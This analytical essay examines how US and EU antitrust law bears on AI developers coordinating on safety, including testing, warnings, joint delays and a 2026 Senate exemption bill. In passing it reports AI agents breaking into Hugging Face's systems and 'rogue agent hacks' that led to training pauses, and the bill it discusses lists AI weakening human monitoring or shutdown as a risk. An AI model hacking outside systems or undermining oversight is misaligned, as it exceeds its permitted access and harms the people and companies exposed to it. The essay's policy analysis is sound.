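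A company does not break the law by announcing what it would do if its rivals acted first, but the rivals' replies can create legal risk. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in September, subscribers suing four developers treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and according to Stan, the subscribers cite this as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

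Two days after the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. These statements help the subscribers more than the public endorsements do, because they point to direct contact between rivals. But they do not show that the companies agreed on a speed, since executives can agree that AI is moving too fast, or work together on testing, without promising each other to delay anything.

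### The same agreements under European law

A US waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, where they sell the same models. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield's *Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (2021) examines how European competition law applies to ways AI companies might cooperate, including the Assist Clause, and suggests steps that would reduce the conflict.

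EU law gives companies a more structured defence than US law does. An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets four conditions:

- it improves products or promotes technical progress
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit
- it restricts no more than is necessary
- it does not eliminate competition

Shared testing could meet all four conditions fairly easily. A pause is more likely than many sustainability agreements to meet the second, because people who use AI would also be among the victims of a large AI disaster. The last is harder to meet if every frontier developer joins the pause. The companies could reply that they would still compete with their existing models and that the pause would be short.

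AI developers would also have to judge this themselves. Washing-machine makers could ask the European Commission to exempt their agreement, but the EU abolished that procedure in 2004. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, but it doesn't have to, and its guidance does not bind courts. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, concludes that Amodei can seek a waiver in the United States but has nobody to ask in Europe, which slightly overstates the difficulty in Europe.

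### How much does the law deter?

Many safety agreements are probably legal, but a company's lawyers may still advise against them. Suppose a joint project would bring a developer $1 million in benefits, and an antitrust case would cost $50 million to defend even if the developer won. A 2 percent chance of being sued would cancel the benefit. The project might save the public far more, but the developer doesn't count those savings.

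Several people close to the industry describe this caution. In a 2024 analysis quoted by Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that "risk-averse" legal teams would block most cooperation between ordinary employees of rival companies unless they received guidance or legal protection. At the end of that year, US agencies instead withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Companies can ask the agencies to review a particular plan, but an answer often takes months. That may be soon enough for a new testing laboratory, but it is too late for researchers who have just found a flaw in a rival's model.

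Other lawyers think the companies exaggerate the problem. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. The two views can both be right, since lawyers may refuse to approve agreements that the law allows. Miller's argument applies better to testing and sharing warnings than to discussing release dates.

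The companies also have an interest in blaming the law. By October they had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" suggests it thought the companies wanted protection from competitors.

Rivalry would limit cooperation even without antitrust law. Just Security, which favours legal protection, accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage the companies from cooperating. A clearer example comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence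 that METR had found most informative, explaining that this information could speed up other developers.

Anthropic gave a commercial reason and perhaps also a safety one, since helping rivals move faster could intensify the race. It did not mention antitrust law, and an antitrust exemption would not have changed its reasons. Some of the removed evidence would presumably have helped other developers and the public judge how fast AI was improving. A developer that keeps such evidence from the public is unlikely to give it to competitors just because sharing it becomes legal.

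### What developers did in late 2026

Antitrust law does not restrict safety steps that developers take alone, so looking at those steps is one way to judge the law's effect. OpenAI paused model training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported a similar step by Anthropic on September 2. Both companies were reacting to specific incidents. Neither had adopted the general slowdown that their executives soon recommended, which is what one would expect if each feared falling behind.

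Developers also copied each other's promises without signing a joint agreement. Constantin reports that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded outside evaluators. Each company can carry out that promise alone, so it poses little antitrust risk.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to create a safety standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. This suggests that uncertainty about the law had not stopped them from discussing standards. US courts generally accept industry safety standards when experts set them through a fair procedure. But in 1988 the Supreme Court let a manufacturer of plastic pipes for electrical wiring recover damages from a steel-pipe maker that had packed a standards meeting with its supporters to keep plastic pipes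 out of the standard. A body run by the three leading developers would invite similar complaints if its tests favoured their models.

Anthropic's statements suggest that antitrust law is not the only reason AI developers have not coordinated a pause. In June the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of pausing. In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. These statements do not strictly conflict, because a company can want an option without wanting to use it. But an antitrust waiver would not produce a pause that the head of a leading developer considers undesirable.

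Amodei still wanted to go more slowly, and proposed that legislation include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. His proposal resembles Alaga and Schuett's fourth version, in which a legal duty replaces the agreement. Many employees had also asked for government help. Fortune (2026) reports that the July petition, signed by Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

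In November, Pachocki proposed that each developer, without a law requiring it, separately adopt "common limits" on its models and promise not to pass a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Lower loss means better prediction. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a loss of about 2.3, while one that gives it 1 in 8 has a loss of about 2.1. A limit of 2.2 would therefore allow the first model but not the second.

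Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, as Pachocki had published OpenAI's. He also warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn by reinforcement to do things such as write code, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

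Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests also tracking how much of a developer's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. If every developer published these figures, rivals could check each other's progress without exchanging data privately. But the figures would also make it easier for developers to keep up a slowdown that harmed customers.

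Antitrust law treats Pachocki's plan differently depending on whether the developers decide separately. If each adopts a limit because it considers faster progress dangerous, they have not made an agreement, even if they all choose the same number. But a developer that would lose customers by adopting the limit alone might adopt it only after its rivals publicly promise to do the same. A plaintiff could then argue that the companies had exchanged assurances, and that the limit was in each company's interest only if the others joined. Public posts in which one chief scientist proposes common limits and another answers with matching data would be evidence for that argument. Developers would face less antitrust risk if each made its promise to a public authority instead, as the four carmakers did with California.

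## How could the law allow safety coordination without sheltering cartels?

Developers can make promises to a public authority only if one is ready to receive them. Until then, those that want to act together have several partial legal protections, and a bill in Congress would add a much broader one.

Suppose developer A tests a new model and finds that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Its closest rival, B, is about to release a similar model. A tells B about the result, and they agree to delay both models by 60 days while they add safeguards. The warning carries little antitrust risk, but the delay is an agreement between competitors to hold back products. Based on the losses assumed earlier for a six-month pause, the companies could owe $120 million in damages for the 60-day delay.

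| Route | Protects the warning? | Protects the delay? | When it helps | Whose lawsuits it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research joint-venture law | If it comes from joint research | No | Now | Government and private |
| 2015 cybersecurity law | Only for cyber threats | No | While in force | Government and private |
| Business review letter | If the Justice Department agrees | Possibly | Often after months | The Justice Department's |
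| New agency guidelines | Possibly | Possibly | Once agencies issue them | The federal agencies' |
| 2026 bill | Yes | Yes, after notice | If Congress passes it | Government and private |
| Legal duty to pause | If the law requires reporting | No agreement needed | If lawmakers pass it | Government and private |

### Joint research without joint limits

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) began in 1984 as a law to reassure companies that wanted to do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the partners also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement, anyone who wins a lawsuit over the venture recovers only their actual losses rather than triple that amount.

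A and B could use the NCRPA to set up a laboratory that tests both companies' models for biological risks. They could not use it for the delay, because it excludes agreements that restrict how the partners market or provide their own products, apart from a few exceptions that don't fit this case. It also excludes limits on the partners' other research, unless they need those limits to protect confidential information, so it would not cover an agreement to stop training new models either. Exclusion doesn't by itself make either agreement illegal, but ordinary antitrust law would apply, including triple damages.

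The court that supervised the American carmakers made a similar distinction in 1982, when it allowed joint research on pollution devices but not agreements to delay them. Companies that do research together can produce something none of them would have made alone, but agreeing to delay only holds back what each could already sell.

Just Security argues that the NCRPA's notification process rarely suits AI safety work, because researchers who find a flaw need to act before anyone can draft a formal contract. This is a fair objection to relying on the Act's limit on damages, which requires a written agreement and a notice. But a venture that never files a notice still has some protection, because it keeps the right to be judged under the rule of reason.

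### The cybersecurity precedent

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies were reluctant to warn competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers had told them it might raise antitrust concerns. That April the agencies announced that antitrust law did not, and should not, prevent legitimate sharing of this kind. Companies remained uncertain, and in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. It exempts competitors from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes.

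The 2015 law also has a clause to avoid protecting cartels. It does not permit companies to fix prices, divide markets, monopolise, organise boycotts, or exchange prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". Such planning information could include the launch date of an unreleased model.

A and B would get little help from this law. It could cover a warning that hackers were trying to steal A's model, but not a warning that the model teaches people to make biological viruses, because that is not a cyber threat. It also doesn't protect agreements to delay products. In February 2026 Congress renewed the law only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft House bill that would extend it through fiscal year 2035.

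According to a Just Security article, the 2015 law may not have changed much about what companies were allowed to do, but it made the rules much clearer. A company's lawyer can approve a warning in minutes if a statute describes it, but may need weeks to prepare an argument that the warning would probably survive the rule of reason.

### Asking the Justice Department first

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The department states its current intentions in a published business review letter. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter makes a federal lawsuit unlikely, but the department can change its position, and subscribers and state attorneys general can still sue.

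A 60-day delay could easily end before the department replied. The government can reply faster when it makes this a priority. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about the emergency within seven days of receiving the necessary information. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey, one expert asks for "prompt (!)" responses on AI too, and another wishes for more confidence in today's agencies.

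Developers could also avoid the wait by asking for approval before anything goes wrong. A and B could submit a standing procedure that names the test, the independent laboratory that runs it, the maximum delay and the information each company would receive. The department could examine it without knowing whose model would fail first or who would profit from a delay. Once it was approved, A and B could follow it on the day of a failure. A procedure fixed in advance is also harder to adapt to one company's commercial needs.

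### The guidelines that nobody has replaced

Guidelines can help companies that never ask for a letter. In April 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which included two "safety zones". The agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market. They also would not normally challenge joint research for reducing innovation if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work.

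Suppose six companies could build frontier models. Joint research by two of them would fall inside the second zone because four others would remain, while joint research by four would fall outside it because only two would remain. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se, so a company could not have relied on either zone to protect an agreement to delay.

In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. Mondaq's *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance* reports that the agencies cited changes in case law since 2000. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

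On February 23, 2026, the FTC and DOJ opened a public inquiry into whether to write new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* gives April 24 as the deadline for comments. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* that the agencies did not publish a draft with the inquiry. Just Security reported in August that the agencies had not issued any guidance on AI security risks, and in November many of the Chamber of Commerce's experts were still asking for it.

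Several organisations used the inquiry to ask for guidance on AI safety. They included the research organisations RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, and groups that usually favour less regulation, such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed fixed safe harbours and exceptions for particular industries, and asked the agencies to look at the facts of each collaboration instead.

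An earlier safe harbour shows why they might worry, since fixed numerical limits that are reasonable when regulators choose them can become loopholes when technology changes. In the 1990s the agencies told hospitals and other health-care providers that they could exchange price information through a third party if, among other conditions, the data were more than three months old and came from at least five providers. Other industries came to rely on the same conditions. The Justice Department dropped the policy in 2023, partly because modern software could use old and combined data to help competitors coordinate. The RealPage settlement sets the minimum age of data at 12 months instead of three.

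The attorneys general have a stronger case on delays than on warnings. A prompt that makes a model ignore its safety rules is easy to recognise, and sharing it gives a rival little information about prices. Agencies could therefore publish a list of such warnings with little risk of sheltering a cartel. Whether a delay is justified depends on which models it covers, how dangerous they are and how long it lasts, so a fixed rule such as "any delay under 90 days is lawful" would encourage companies to agree to delays just short of the limit.

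Federal guidelines, like review letters, would leave state attorneys general and subscribers free to sue. Only legislation could reliably protect a company from both.

### What the 2026 bill would allow

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. A Republican and a Democrat introduced a companion bill in the House. It covers six kinds of risk from AI:

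- a hostile country, or an entity it controls, steals, distills or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
- AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, with serious effects on security or public health
- AI substantially weakens people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down
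- AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates one of the dangers above
- outsiders can gain unauthorised access to AI in a way that creates one of these dangers or benefits a hostile country

The list leaves out many other harms, including fraud and discrimination. It covers the "potential" for each danger without setting a minimum probability, so companies would not have to show that a disaster was likely.

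The bill would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce a covered risk. To use the second exemption, they would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period.

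A and B's agreement would fit the second item on the list. They could send their notice in the morning and begin the delay that afternoon. If subscribers sued, A and B could raise the exemption as an affirmative defence, but they would have to prove it was more likely than not that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill allows other purposes to account for no more than an "insubstantial" part of what they did.

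This burden of proof gives companies a reason to keep commercial staff out of safety discussions. If one of A's executives had written that the delay would "protect our subscription revenue until spring", the subscribers' lawyers could use the message to argue that safety was not the exclusive purpose. Even if the delay was lawful, A and B could spend years defending it, because a court often needs evidence about the companies' motives before it can rule on an affirmative defence.

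The bill would protect them from state claims as well as federal ones. Its definition of antitrust law comes from the 2015 cybersecurity law and covers state laws that are consistent with the federal ones. The bill adds that two laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict".

The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove their defence. A court could also stop a delay that met every condition if the attorney general showed it was likely to increase the covered risks overall. For instance, B's new model might be much better at finding security flaws, so holding it back could leave hospitals open to attack. The attorney general could not stop an exempt delay merely because it raised prices or lasted longer than necessary.

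### A narrower bill on the surface

Supporters describe the bill mainly as a way to share warnings about distillation. Senator Adam Schiff's office, in its summary *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, reports that Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. The summary lists sharing information and assistance as things companies can do. It also mentions notice before "any coordinated action", but doesn't explain that such action can include jointly delaying new models.

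According to the same summary, price fixing, market division, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal. But the bill's clause about those practices applies only to the exemption for sharing information, not to the exemption for delays. The clause also omits customer lists and information about future competitive planning, which are both on the 2015 law's list.

A and B still could not use the bill to agree on a price, because a price agreement doesn't delay or limit AI. The bill is less clear about market division and boycotts. If A promised to deploy its model only to businesses and B only to consumers, they could describe both promises as limits on deployment, but they would then have to prove that safety was the exclusive purpose.

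The clause may leave out boycotts because a full ban on them might defeat one of the bill's main purposes. If three developers offer their best models only to trusted customers for the first month to prevent distillation, everyone else could call it a boycott. Lawmakers could instead allow joint limits on access only under published security rules that any customer can meet, and apply the rest of the clause to delays as well.

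In June Representative Bob Latta offered an earlier version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It protected exchanges of information and assistance for "coordinating strategies" that involved delays, whereas the July bill expressly protects agreements to delay. The change gives A and B more certainty, but it also means that the exemption covers restraint as well as discussion of it.

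Just Security's account is the most detailed argument for the bill, but its writers are not neutral. Through the Law Reform Institute, they developed a proposal on the topic in 2025, advised the sponsors' offices and endorsed the bill. They conclude that the bill's safeguards make anticompetitive abuse "highly unlikely". Google, one of the companies the bill would protect, also supports it, according to Schiff's office.

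By late summer the bill had made little progress. The House version had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics' tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). At the end of August, PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* still listed the Senate version as introduced, the first stage of the process. In mid-November the Chamber of Commerce's experts were still debating whether Congress should create an exemption, which suggests the bill had not yet become law.

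Supporters also tried a faster route through the defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in it earlier in the year. Opposition became more visible after Amodei's September essay. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption, according to Huamani. wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026) shows that the Senate assigned the bill to the Judiciary Committee, on which Hawley sits.

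Some of the Chamber of Commerce's experts object to any exemption passed by Congress. They fear that politics will shape the rules and that technology will soon make them obsolete, whereas agencies can easily revise guidance. But guidance would not have stopped the subscribers' lawsuit against the four developers, and even the subscribers say they don't object to companies asking for an exemption. A law that expired after a few years would address part of the experts' concern, because Congress would have to review it.

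### Permission from a state

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state can allow AI developers to coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law, so companies need not wait for Congress. Courts have recognised this kind of power since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted raisin sales to keep prices up. The Court decided that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to stop states from regulating their own economies.

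Private companies get this protection only if the state clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and its officials actively supervise what the companies do. A governor's praise for A and B's delay would meet neither condition. The Justice Department made a similar point about California's role in the four carmakers' emissions deal.

A state law could instead require an official to examine A's failed test, decide whether B's model needed the same treatment, and approve or reject the 60 days. But a state that wanted to attract AI companies might supervise them leniently, and its decisions would affect customers across the country. The draft House bill that Roll Call describes would also override state AI laws for three years, which could block this approach if the override covered state supervision of safety agreements.

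### A duty to pause

A law could also require any developer whose model fails a biological-risk test to withhold it until the problem is fixed. Each developer would have to wait if its own model failed, whatever its competitors did. Developers wouldn't need promises from each other, so they would have no agreement for a court to examine.

Passing such a law may take years, but an authority that already has the power can act quickly. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models for 18 days, and no other developer had to agree. But export controls were not designed to decide whether a model is safe. A legal duty would need a published test and a way to appeal.

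A duty also binds companies that would never join a voluntary pact, including smaller ones. This matters because a dangerous model does the same damage whoever releases it. But a duty can also protect large companies from competition. If the required tests cost $5 million per model, a developer with $5 billion in annual sales spends 0.1 percent of that revenue on testing each model, while one with $10 million in sales spends 50 percent. Ferguson raised this worry in September, describing AI companies as seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to Godoy. A government could reduce the problem by paying for the tests or by requiring them only for models above a certain level of capability.

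The main weakness of a legal duty to pause is that a test written in 2026 might miss a danger that appears in 2027, so exemptions for sharing warnings would still be useful even with such a duty in place.

### Keeping revenue out of the delay

Developer A has a good reason to delay its model, which has just failed a test. B's delay needs a separate justification. If B's model also fails, holding it back directly reduces the danger. If nobody has tested B's model, a short delay gives an evaluator time to do so. If B's model passes, a longer delay doesn't make that model safer, but it does protect A's revenue.

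Suppose A would lose $3 million a day in sales if B launched while A was waiting. The prospect of losing $180 million over 60 days would strongly tempt A to release its own model too early. B's promise to wait removes that temptation, so A could argue that even delaying B's safe model reduces the risk. But the promise also protects $180 million of A's sales from competition and leaves B's customers without a safe product during the delay. A's argument might still succeed under the bill, because the test is the companies' purpose, not whether they could have achieved it with less harm to competition.

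A law that required A to hold back its failed model would remove the same temptation without stopping B. Where no such law exists, the exemption could at least make each model's delay depend on that model's own test. An independent evaluator would run the tests and tell B only that A's model had failed, what the danger was and how to check for it. B doesn't need A's revenue forecasts, prices or new release date to make its own model safe.

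The delay should also end automatically. The bill sets no maximum length, so two companies could agree to wait "until both models are safe" and take a year to decide. Under a stricter rule, each company could launch its model as soon as that model passed. Even without a pass, the delay would end after 60 days unless an evaluator found that the danger remained. Any extension would need a new notice with fresh evidence.

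An older statute, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, has several of these protections. It lets companies make voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials supervise the meetings, and an agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In 2020 the government used this law to coordinate pandemic supplies, but the agreement took effect about five months after the national emergency began. The government could use a similar procedure to approve a standing plan for AI, but the procedure would be too slow if it began only after a test had failed.

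Secrecy is another weakness of the bill. Under the NCRPA the government publishes a notice of each joint venture that wants the limit on damages, but the bill would keep notices of joint delays from the public. Technical details of a danger should stay secret, but the department could usually publish the names of the companies, the type of risk and the end date. Without that information, subscribers and competitors might not know that the companies had agreed to a delay.

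### Smaller rivals

If only A and B delay, a smaller developer, C, may benefit, because it can win customers while they wait. But an agreement that also restricts other companies' models could harm C. The bill protects agreements to limit the "use" or "deployment" of AI without specifying whose AI. A and B might persuade the main cloud-computing companies, which rent out the computers that AI models run on, to refuse any model that had not passed A and B's test. If C could not get its model tested for six months, a safety measure that delayed A and B by 60 days would keep C out of the market for three times as long.

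The companies would have to show that they did this only to reduce a covered risk. They might succeed if they sincerely believed that untested models were dangerous, even if C's model was safe. A clearer rule would exempt only limits that developers accept on their own models, and leave restrictions on other companies to a public authority.

A and B could also hurt C without restricting it. Suppose they spent the 60 days developing a filter that blocks dangerous questions about viruses, and kept it to themselves. C might then have to release its model without the filter, and customers might avoid the model as unsafe. Giving C access to the test and the filter at cost would help it compete and reduce the danger to the public. If A and B refused to share the filter, a court should find it harder to believe that safety was their only purpose.
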